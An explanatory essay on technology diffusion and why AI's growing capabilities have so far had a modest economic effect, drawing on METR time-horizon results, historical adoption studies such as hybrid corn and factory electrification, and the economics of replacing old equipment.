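# Slow Technology Diffusion and the Speed of AI-Driven Economic Change

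## What technology diffusion is and why it bears on AI and growth

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users after it becomes available. Economists and historians study it because a technology can exist for decades before it changes how much a country produces. People first have to hear of the technology, pay for it, rearrange their work around it and sometimes get permission to use it, and the inventor controls almost none of this.

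The gap between what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what it has done to the economy is unusually wide. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it a day later. According to the Hindustan Times's *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), AI had already solved hundreds of other old problems since September. Meanwhile, output per hour worked in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close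 to the average since late 2019 given in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

Software work shows the same advance in a way that is easier to compare with a job. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays skilled people to carry out a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's "time horizon" as the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person eight hours, however long the model itself takes. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the task set to measure well, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.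 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that leading models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The economy has stayed so calm partly because such tests overstate what the systems can do. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can score the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, the staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Understanding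 AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

Internal records from AI companies are consistent with this. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A firm needs a higher success rate to leave a task unsupervised. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam found that the success rate was 80 per cent for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he made some adjustments, and about nine minutes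 at Google. Extrapolations from benchmark scores had put these task lengths 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

Weak performance on real work cannot be the whole explanation, though. In March the OpenAI agents had managed only 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour assignments, so their success rate on real work doubled in seven months. Firms also do not hand over everything that a model can do. When the 16-hour results came out in May, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record would not by itself persuade American companies to delegate. Diffusion concerns this gap between how useful AI is at work and how much firms use it, which is separate from the gap between test scores and usefulness at work.

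### Invention, innovation and diffusion

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion, which people conflate in everyday speech. Invention produces a method or capability. Innovation turns it into a product people can use. Diffusion is the spread of that product through a population. It includes early adoption, when individuals try the product, and later adaptation, when organisations change to suit it.

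Paul Ohm, reviewing Narayanan and Kapoor's work for the legal journal Jotwell in June 2026, illustrates the distinction with an example from law. The invention is a new language model that an AI company trains. The innovation is a legal research tool that a software firm builds on the model. Diffusion is the process of getting many law firms to adopt the tool.

These steps take different amounts of time. The model is available to build on once the AI company finishes training it. The software firm then has to connect it to a library of court decisions and stop it from inventing cases, a well-known fault of language models, which may take months of testing. After that, the law firm's partners must decide whether to trust the tool with clients' confidential papers, who is responsible for mistakes, how to train junior staff, and what to charge for work that used to take an hour and now takes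 ten minutes. A better model would not shorten those discussions, and it may lengthen the software firm's part because the testing has to start again.

Narayanan also gives each stage its own measure: benchmarks for inventions, "uplift" studies (trials of how much better people work with the product than without it) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for adaptation. The Riemann proof and the productivity figure therefore concern the first and last stages. Passing the bar exam is likewise a result about the model, and Narayanan objects to headlines about such results because lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

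However, the stages do not run strictly in order. Developers learn from watching people use a product, so slow adoption also slows innovation. Narayanan gives the example of driverless cars, which needed experience on real roads to improve, but safety limited how quickly they could gain it.

### Terms for adoption and growth

A technology input is a good or service that embodies a technology and that firms use in production, such as an electric motor, a delivery van, or an AI model that a company rents over the internet. Economists call a technology general-purpose if most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. AI is a natural candidate, since the same model can draft a contract and debug a program.

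The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country, sector or firm. Intensity of use is how much adopters use the technology. For example, a company that buys a single chatbot subscription has ended its adoption lag but changed almost nothing.

Narayanan cites figures from the early years of chatbots that show how much hangs on intensity. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but it assisted only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours. He puts the resulting gain in output per hour at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Behind both ends of that range lies the same simple product:

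gain in output per hour ≈ share of working hours assisted × time saved in each assisted hour

with the time saved set at one quarter. The share of people who have ever tried the technology does not appear in the formula at all. A survey can report near-universal adoption while the economic effect stays small, and the effect can then grow severalfold without a single new user.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a given period, and GDP growth is the percentage change in that value after adjusting for inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of hours. In the third quarter of 2026, the output of American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent and hours worked grew at 0.1 per cent, which is consistent with the 3.6 per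 cent productivity growth that The Tribune reported.

Labour productivity can rise simply because each worker has more machinery. To separate that from real improvements in method, economists use total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital, where capital means equipment, buildings and software. They weight the two inputs by their shares of national income:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × growth in hours)

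Suppose output and capital both grow by 3 per cent in a year and hours by 1 per cent, and capital receives a third of income. Labour productivity then rises by about 2 per cent. TFP rises by 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3 per cent, and the other 0.7 percentage points of labour productivity growth come from the extra capital per hour of work. TFP is what remains after the subtraction, so it also includes any measurement error.

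The choice of measure matters for AI because GDP, labour productivity and TFP can rise at different stages. A company that builds a data centre, the warehouse of computers on which AI models run, adds to GDP during construction, before any customer has used it. Once the computers are running, they count as capital and can raise labour productivity by increasing the amount of capital per worker. TFP rises only when a country's hospitals, banks and builders get more from the same people and equipment. A boom in AI investment is therefore weak evidence of diffusion, even when it adds a lot to GDP.

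### What makes an economy established

An established economy already makes what its people want with older technology. Its firms own equipment that is paid for and still works, and they have signed supply contracts that run for years. Its workers trained for years in the current methods. Legislators wrote its laws with the old technology in mind, so a rule may require a driver, a signature or a doctor where the new technology would need none. Some firms and professions earn their living from the present arrangement and would lose from a change. A new technology therefore has to be better than the existing one by a wide enough margin to cover the cost and trouble of replacing it.

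Building from nothing removes most of that test. A town that never had telephone wires can put up mobile masts without having to deal with an old network. A new company can hire people who already like the new tools, choose software to suit them and write its procedures around them, and it has no older product that might lose sales. But it also starts without customers, reputation or cash flow, and it always depends partly on the existing economy. Even the newest AI company buys electricity from an existing grid, builds on land under existing planning rules, and sells mostly to people who earned their money somewhere else.

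### The argument and how it could fail

The case for expecting a slow economic effect from AI has three steps:

1. Established economies absorb new technology inputs slowly.
2. AI is a new technology input.
3. AI's effect on output will therefore trail its abilities.

Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. The reasoning, as summarized in an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, is that the speed of adoption determines the pace of technological change, and economic, social and infrastructural factors slow adoption.

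The conclusion is about timing, so someone can accept it and still believe that AI will eventually change the economy as much as electricity did, or more. It is also compatible with rapid improvement in AI, which widens the gap between what the models can do and how companies use them. If time horizons double every 3.6 months for three years, they double ten times, and the newest models can handle tasks about a thousand times as long as the models of three years before. A company whose working methods date from the start of that period is still organized around those much weaker models. An ordinary delay in adoption would therefore be enough, with progress this fast, to produce roughly the puzzle of late 2026.

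The first step generalises from history and the second classifies AI with earlier technologies. The link between them is weak because past technologies spread slowly for particular reasons, such as the price of new machinery or the years it took to train people. The conclusion follows only if those reasons also apply to AI. They may not, in which case AI could spread unusually fast. AI reaches a firm through computers and internet connections the firm already has, takes instructions in ordinary language, and can do some of the work of its own installation. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that a gradual start places AI in the same class as earlier technologies.

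The argument could also fail even if its first step is correct. Established firms might adopt AI as slowly as history suggests, while output grows in new companies that organise themselves around AI from the beginning and take customers from established firms or serve markets those firms never did.

The AI companies themselves provide the closest available test of that possibility. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Scores on the company's own index of model ability had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and as of October 2026 METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff with access to the strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, though that figure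 comes from informal polls and interviews. Naam reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up and leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

Even on the more cautious reading, Anthropic's researchers adopted new models within months, in a workplace with little old equipment, no licensing board and a staff who build the technology. A hospital has none of those advantages. The two sides have not settled how much of a country's output could come from firms more like Anthropic than like the hospital. The second objection depends more on that share than on how capable the models become.

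## How long past technologies took to spread

Economists have measured the spread of new technologies since the 1950s, and their results are the main evidence that established economies absorb technology slowly. The early studies counted adopters. If one plots the share of farmers or firms that use a new technology against time, the line usually has an S shape: adoption is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last holdouts come round. The simplest formula for such an S-curve is the logistic:

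share(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the date, m is the date at which half of the possible users have adopted, and k sets the speed of adoption. A larger m moves the curve later without changing its shape, and a larger k makes the curve steeper. The share grows at a rate of k × share × (1 − share), so growth depends on both how many people use the technology and how many could still adopt it. Growth peaks at date m, when the share is rising by k/4 a year.

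A common measure of speed is the time adoption takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Rearranging the formula gives

k(t − m) = ln(share / (1 − share))

At 10 per cent there is one user for every nine non-users, so the right-hand side is ln(1/9), or about −2.2. At 90 per cent it is ln(9), or about +2.2. The two values are 4.4 apart, so going from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 4.4/k years, which is about nine years if k is 0.5 and 44 years if k is 0.1.

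### Hybrid corn and industrial machinery

Griliches (1957) made the logistic curve a standard tool in economics with *Hybrid Corn*, which fitted it to data from 31 American states and 132 smaller farming districts. Hybrid corn, bred by crossing specially inbred lines, yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than the varieties it replaced. Iowa farmers planted 6 per cent of their corn acreage with it in 1935 and 90 per cent in 1940. The rearranged formula gives −2.75 for 1935 and 2.2 for 1940, a rise of 4.95 in five years. So k was about 0.99, the midpoint fell in late 1937, and the climb from 10 to 90 per cent took about four and a half years.

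Other states started later, climbed more slowly or levelled off at a lower share, and Griliches traced much of this variation to profit. A hybrid that grew well in Iowa might not grow well in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new seed for each region, and seed companies went first where they could sell the most. Griliches (1960) reports in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that parts of Iowa reached 10 per cent in 1936 and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Once the seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where yields were already high, because the same percentage gain meant more extra bushels per acre. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids were profitable only on better or irrigated land, and their share levelled off at about 30 to 60 per cent.

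The effects of profit and poverty on adoption are hard to separate in this evidence, because most American regions where corn did badly also had poor farmers. Griliches's best reply was to point to the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor but still adopted slowly.

The low ceilings in the west also make early adoption figures hard to extrapolate. Multiplying the whole formula by the final share accounts for a ceiling. In its first years, a curve that will level off at 40 per cent looks almost the same as a slightly later curve that will level off at 100 per cent, so rapid early growth is little help in predicting where adoption will stop.

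In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), Mansfield asked the same questions about firms, using twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways. Most of these innovations required expensive new equipment. Mansfield assumed that the fraction of remaining firms that adopt an innovation in a given period depends on how many firms already use it, how profitable it is and how much it costs to install. From this he derived a logistic curve. Metcalfe reports in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to adopt an important innovation. Profitability and the size of the investment accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in speed. The fit is impressive, but the sample included only twelve innovations, and the data came from major firms.

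A good fit also doesn't show why the curve is S-shaped, because different explanations produce the same shape. Firms may learn from each other, so that each adopter makes the next one more likely. Or they may differ in size and costs, so that a falling price makes adoption worthwhile for a few firms, then for many, then for the rest. Metcalfe adds that the speed of adoption can change, because suppliers improve the new technology as it spreads and makers of the old one improve theirs in response. Historians call this improvement in the old technology the sailing ship effect, because shipbuilders improved sailing ships once steam had become a rival.

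### Estimating when a technology reached a country

Counting adopters requires surveys of individual firms or farms, which exist for only a few technologies and countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, instead used national totals, such as steamship tonnage, the number of cars or electricity generated. This let them cover 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries.

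Their method relies on the way such totals grow. Just after a technology arrives in a country, its use multiplies quickly because it starts from almost nothing. Growth then slows towards a steady rate. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give a simplified version of the curve:

log of usage = a + b × t + c × ln(t − v − D)

The year of invention is v and the adoption lag is D, so t − v − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The slope of this curve is b + c/(years since arrival). The second term is c/5 five years after arrival and c/50 after fifty years. If b and c are the same everywhere for a given technology, a researcher can use how quickly the curve is flattening to work out how long ago the technology arrived, even without data from the first years.

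A later start shifts a country's curve to the right. Lower intensity of use reduces a and shifts the curve down without changing its bend. Comin and Hobijn use this difference to distinguish a country that started late from one that started early but never used the technology much. They also adjust for national income, since richer countries buy more of everything.

Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier draft of the same paper, illustrates this with steam and motor ships. The American curve was already fairly flat in the early data, which implies that the technology arrived in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. The estimated arrival dates are 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Japan's curve starts later than Argentina's but lies above it, which means that Japan used the ships more heavily once it had them.

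All these dates are inferred from how a curve bends, and the method often fails. The draft had enough data for 1,278 pairs of country and technology, but nearly a third of them gave an arrival date more than ten years before the technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn discarded those and a smaller number of imprecise estimates, and kept 836. Some of the failures came from African countries where civil war or decolonisation had disrupted the usual pattern of adoption, so the results describe cases that followed that pattern more closely.

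In the published paper, countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after invention. In the draft, the average lag was 47 years but the median was 35, because some very long lags raised the average. The lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years. More than half of the variation came from differences between technologies and less than a fifth from differences between countries, so when forecasting from a historical lag, the choice of technology matters more than the choice of country.

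Two later studies extended the work and found almost the same average. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink and his co-authors, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, estimated 41 years for 31 technologies, also in 139 countries. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, since all three studies share a method and much of their data. The averages also combine very different technologies:

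| Technology | Year the count starts | Average lag in years, Comin and Mestieri | Average lag in years, Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 117 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | – | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
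| Electric vehicles | 1973 | – | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | 2 |

### Shorter lags and uneven use

Newer technologies have mostly reached countries sooner after being invented. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, the lag between invention and arrival shrank by an average of 4.3 years for every ten years later a technology was invented. The trend was almost as strong before 1950 as after, so neither computers nor recent globalisation can have started it. Fink and colleagues report that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, but the only two post-2000 technologies in their table, 3G and 4G, have average lags of seven and two years.

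Part of the fall in average lags comes from how the researchers built their samples. Comin and Hobijn's data ended in 2003, and they required more than ten annual observations for each country and technology. A country that first went online in 1998, 15 years after the starting date for the internet, would have had too few observations to be included, so its lag could not lengthen the average. Slow adopters of the telegraph had more than a century to enter the data. This bias should be smaller among rich countries, which adopted computers and the internet early, but Comin and Mestieri found that lags fell there too, by about 0.8 per cent for each year later that a technology was invented. So the trend is probably real, but less steep than the raw averages suggest.

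The trend toward shorter lags is also far from a reliable rule. Solar power and electric vehicles have much longer lags than mobile phones and computers of similar age. A phone network can start with a few masts and customers who buy their own handsets, whereas solar power had to compete with existing power stations and for decades was too expensive to do so widely. Extrapolating the trend in a straight line also soon gives absurd results. If lags kept falling by 4.3 years per decade from the personal computer's 14 years, a technology invented around 2005 would have no lag at all.

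Newer technologies have reached poorer countries sooner, but this has not led to equal use. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the average non-Western country uses a technology about half as intensively as Western countries do, after adjusting for income. For most of the last two centuries, this gap grew. The car, for example, reached poorer countries sooner than the steamship had, but the difference in use after it arrived was larger. In the WIPO estimates, the gap closes for 2G, 3G and 4G, and developing countries are ahead on 4G. However, the data for these three technologies measure how many people live within reach of a network, not how many use it.

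In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that diffusion doesn't follow a logistic S-curve once the data include how much each adopter uses. The share of people using a technology can't exceed 100 per cent, but the amount they use can keep growing. A household that already has electricity can buy a refrigerator, then an air conditioner, then an electric car. Similarly, the hours of work that AI assists could keep rising after the share of firms using it has levelled off. Use can also fall while a technology is still available everywhere, as happened to the telegraph in the United States.

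### What a 45-year average can say about AI

An average lag of 45 years doesn't imply that AI will change little before the second half of the century, partly because the figure describes the average country. Steam and motor ships took more than a century to reach the average country but only 25 years to reach the United States. Comin and Mestieri's trend lines put the typical lag in Western countries (in which they include Japan) at about 37 years for a technology invented in 1820 and about nine years for one invented in 2000. In the rest of the world, the lag fell from about 79 years to 12. The Western figures are the relevant ones for growth in the leading economies.

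A country's speed of adoption can also change. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did. They adopted newer ones about as quickly as rich countries, and their incomes rose very fast over the same decades. Comin and Hobijn attribute at least a quarter of the income differences between countries to differences in technology adoption.

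The choice of starting date is a bigger problem. These studies count from invention, and a usable product often comes many years later. In 1918 the plant breeder Donald Jones proposed the cross that made hybrid seed practical, but experiment stations in the Corn Belt first distributed hybrids to farmers in commercial quantities in 1933. The lag for solar power starts with a silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954, and the lag for electric vehicles with a General Motors prototype in 1973. For 4G, however, Fink and his co-authors start from the commercial launch in Norway. Some of the difference between 56 years and two comes from these different starting points.

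AI has several possible starting dates. Researchers built the first trainable neural networks in the late 1950s, Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Adding 45 years to each gives the early 2000s, 2062 and 2067, so the forecast depends on the starting date. Starting from ChatGPT most closely matches how these studies date 4G, while starting from the 1950s networks most closely matches how they date solar power.

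Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with good data in both rich and poor countries, so their sample leaves out inventions that never caught on. Their averages describe how long successful technologies took to spread and can't be used to estimate a new technology's chance of success. This matters little for a comparison with AI as a whole, which already has a mass market. It matters more for particular uses, such as automated legal advice or AI tutors, some of which may never spread.

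The lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, and AI has already arrived in the United States. Comin and Hobijn's model also applies the lag to every improved version of a technology, so a country with a 20-year lag always uses methods that are 20 years old. For AI, this lag can also be short, because a firm that rents a model over the internet can use a new version the day it is released, though the firm's procedures may still be designed for the old one.

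In an economy like the American one, a new technology still has to spread from its first users to most of the country's work, and this can take much less time than its arrival or much more. Hybrid corn took 17 years to get from Jones's proposal to 6 per cent of Iowa's corn acreage, then five more to reach 90 per cent. Electricity took longer to spread than to arrive. New York had the first commercial power station in 1882, but American factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

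Spread within a country also happens at two levels, across firms and inside each firm, because a firm that adopts a technology rarely uses it for everything at once. Almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. In a later study, Mansfield examined 30 American railways that were replacing steam locomotives with diesel. Metcalfe reports that more than 70 per cent took over eight years to complete the change, and 10 per cent took over 14. The share of an industry's work done with a technology is roughly the share of firms using it multiplied by the share of their work for which they use it. If half the firms in an industry use AI for a fifth of their work, about a tenth of the industry's work is done with AI.

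Mansfield's results allow a rough estimate of how long both layers take together. Suppose that 5 per cent of an industry's firms have adopted an innovation and that half have done so five to ten years later. On a logistic curve, 90 per cent will have adopted it about nine to 18 years after the start. If the last of those firms then need eight years to convert fully, the innovation takes over most of the industry's work in roughly 17 to 26 years. That is much less than 45 years, but still very slow compared with the progress of AI models, whose time horizons double every few months. Mansfield's firms were buying locomotives and heavy machinery, and how far their timetable applies to AI depends on how much of their delay came from the price and long life of that equipment.

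## Why firms keep old equipment and old ways of working

The railways that Mansfield studied went on running steam locomotives for years after they had bought their first diesels. This was not necessarily a mistake. The money a firm has spent on its old equipment is gone whatever it does next, so only the costs it can still avoid should affect the decision. A firm should scrap a working machine only if

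running cost of the old machine > running cost of the new machine + capital cost of the new machine

The capital cost is the yearly cost of owning the machine, mainly interest on the purchase price and the machine's loss of value.

Suppose an old type of machine costs 70 a year to run and 30 a year to own, and a new type costs 40 to run and 40 to own. A new company chooses the new type because it costs 80 a year in total, compared with 100 for the old one. An established company that already owns the old type keeps it, because running it costs 70 and replacing it would cost 80. Both companies are right, even though they make the same product in the same year and know the same facts.

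Competition doesn't necessarily change this. If new companies push the price of the product down to their own full cost of 80, the established company still covers its running cost of 70 and has 10 left towards the 30 it had counted on, so its owners are better off keeping the machine than scrapping it. They switch when the full cost of the new type falls below 70, or when the old machine wears out and they have to buy something anyway. They would also switch if they could sell the old machine for enough. If its resale value is worth 15 a year, keeping it costs 85 in total, more than the 80 for the new type. Firms are therefore more likely to keep equipment that nobody else can use, such as a dam or a piece of software written for one company, than equipment with a good second-hand market.

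A change in wages can reverse the decision even if the machines stay the same. Suppose wages make up 50 of the old machine's yearly running cost and 20 of the new one's. If wages rise by 40 per cent, the old machine's running cost rises from 70 to 90 a year, while the new one's full cost rises from 80 to 88. The established company then replaces a machine it was previously right to keep.

The rule also gives a rough timetable. If machines last 20 years and an industry owns equal numbers of every age, firms that replace machines only as they wear out will replace 5 per cent of them a year, and half will be of the new type after ten years. A growing industry modernises faster, even if its managers are no more willing to take risks, because every machine that adds capacity is of the new type. If the industry expands by 5 per cent a year, about 69 per cent of its machines will be of the new type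 after ten years.

Before a new technology pays off, firms usually need to make complementary investments in training, redesign, data and software. For AI, the technology itself may be the smallest expense. Suppose an AI subscription costs 5 a year and cuts a department's running cost from 70 to 50, but requires new procedures and training that cost the equivalent of 20 a year. The department's total cost would rise from 70 to 75, so it is better off as it is.

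### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

American factories took about four decades to go from their first electric motor to having motors on most machines. David (1990) examined this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, when economists were wondering why advances in microelectronics had brought so little measured productivity growth.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric motors replaced. In most factories, a single water wheel or steam engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from there to the machines. In buildings with several storeys, belts ran between floors through holes that let fire spread. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned from morning to night even when few machines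 were in use, and one broken shaft could stop an entire room.

When manufacturers began using electric motors in 1883, they used them to turn the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing pulleys. Electricity let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Steam was usually still cheaper for large plants without a cheap source of water power.

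In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. With this "group drive", one department could stop while the others kept working, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 per cent. But energy accounted for only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so saving a quarter of it lowered the total by less than 1 per cent. The fuel saving alone gave firms little reason to convert.

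The last stage, "unit drive", put a motor on each machine. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, while a shared motor only had to handle the average of a group. It also usually cost more to install, but it let machines stand in the order in which the work passed through them. Without shafts overhead there was room for cranes and better lighting, and the US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These accounts came from enthusiasts at a technical meeting, so they probably describe the best cases.

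To get those gains, firms had to change much more than the source of power. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes the ideal building for unit drive as a single-storey factory in which materials moved in a line. Its walls could be lighter because they no longer held up the shafting. Factories also needed fewer labourers to carry materials back and forth, and reliable long-term employees became more valuable because a stoppage at one point now disrupted the whole flow.

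To electrify, factories also depended on toolmakers and electric utilities. Toolmakers had always built machines to run from belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 per cent of their models to individual motors, and a textbook from 1928 still described built-in motors as a trend. Most factories with motors in 1909 generated their own electricity, which small firms could rarely afford. By 1919 utilities supplied 57 per cent of the motor capacity in manufacturing. Some utilities also helped manufacturers adopt motors. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and provided the engineering work for free.

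The following figures, all from Devine, show electric motors' share of the power capacity that drove factory machinery, next to two measures of manufacturing productivity:

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | about 53% | 187 | 49 |
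| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12 per cent in the 1910s and by 72 per cent in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital rose by half after falling for forty years. David and Wright report that manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, after three decades below 1 per cent. The acceleration reached 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so a few inventions in particular industries can't explain it.

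The surge came after electricity already supplied half of the power that drove factory machinery, which makes sense if many of the earlier motors were turning shafts in old buildings. Devine dates the wide use of unit drive to the years after the First World War, and notes that few manufacturers were willing to write off installed equipment early. David and Wright likewise say the pace was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing plants that still worked was unprofitable. These manufacturers were following the replacement rule. In an extreme case, a shoe factory in Maine kept its motor-driven line shaft until 1962.

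Other things changed around 1920 besides electricity, however. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier. Utilities had cut their real rates sharply, and firms were investing heavily in new plant. These changes all favour the new technology under the replacement rule. Higher wages raise the running cost of an old plant that needs more labour, cheaper power lowers the running cost of an electric one, and in a building boom more firms choose their equipment from scratch. Growth-accounting studies, including David's, attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing TFP to electrification.

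In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2022) compared industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, both near early hydroelectric plants and further away. Labour productivity rose quickly where electricity was most useful and easiest to get, and changes in organisation followed soon after. This challenges another part of the usual story, that factories needed a long time to learn what to do with electricity. National productivity would still grow slowly if each factory gained soon after converting but conversions were spread over 30 years. The results suggest that more of the delay came before adoption than after it.

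### Which cotton mills converted

Finding out which factories were slow to electrify requires data on individual factories, not just national totals. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used reports that North Carolina's labour department collected from individual manufacturers, including 714 cotton mills. Between 1905 and 1926, the share of the mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent, while the share using steam fell from 82 to 17 per cent.

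Damron compared each mill before and after it converted, and with mills that did not convert in the same years, and found that electricity raised output per worker by about 10 per cent and TFP by about 9 per cent. This method accounts for lasting differences between mills, such as a better location, but not for changes that happened at the same time as conversion. If a new manager bought motors and also ran the mill better, for example, the estimate would overstate the effect of electricity.

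Electric mills had more spindles and more horsepower per worker, but this explained little of their gain in output per worker. They did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. Damron infers that most of the gain came from rearranging the factory. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 10 per cent more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water produced hardly any more. The partly electric mills were much larger, so size may explain some of the difference, but the result fits the idea that a factory gains little from electric motors while it keeps its old drive shafts.

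The pattern of adoption closely fits the replacement rule. Mills that used only steam were about eight percentage points more likely to electrify by the next report than mills that used only water. A steam engine burned coal every day, while water was free once the owner had built the dam, so switching to electricity saved water mills less in running costs. A mill's initial productivity made no difference to whether it electrified, which counts against the idea that only badly run firms were slow.

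New cotton mills adopted electricity sooner than existing ones, and after 1915 the great majority of new mills opened with it. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity. Three of those 19 had bought old factories, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. Access to the grid mattered in other industries too. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, but the effect disappeared beyond that distance.

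Regions that industrialized earlier could therefore end up with older technology. In 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77 per cent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but 41 per cent in Massachusetts, where the industry was much older.

### Telephone operators and linked tasks

A machine that does one job may be hard to install if many other jobs depend on how people do that one. At AT&T, the largest American company for most of the twentieth century, operators connected telephone lines by hand and at one time made up more than half of the workforce. Inventors had produced a mechanical switch in the 1880s, but AT&T began installing such switches only in the late 1910s, and automating the work took nearly a century, according to Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

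AT&T is unlikely to have lacked money or technical staff. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to links between switching and almost everything else the company did. AT&T had built its production system around operators, and it began to automate only after it had adapted the organisation and the switches to each other. For example, a caller can ask an operator for a person by name, and the operator can note down who should pay for the call. A mechanical switch needs a number, a telephone that can send it, and a directory that lists it.

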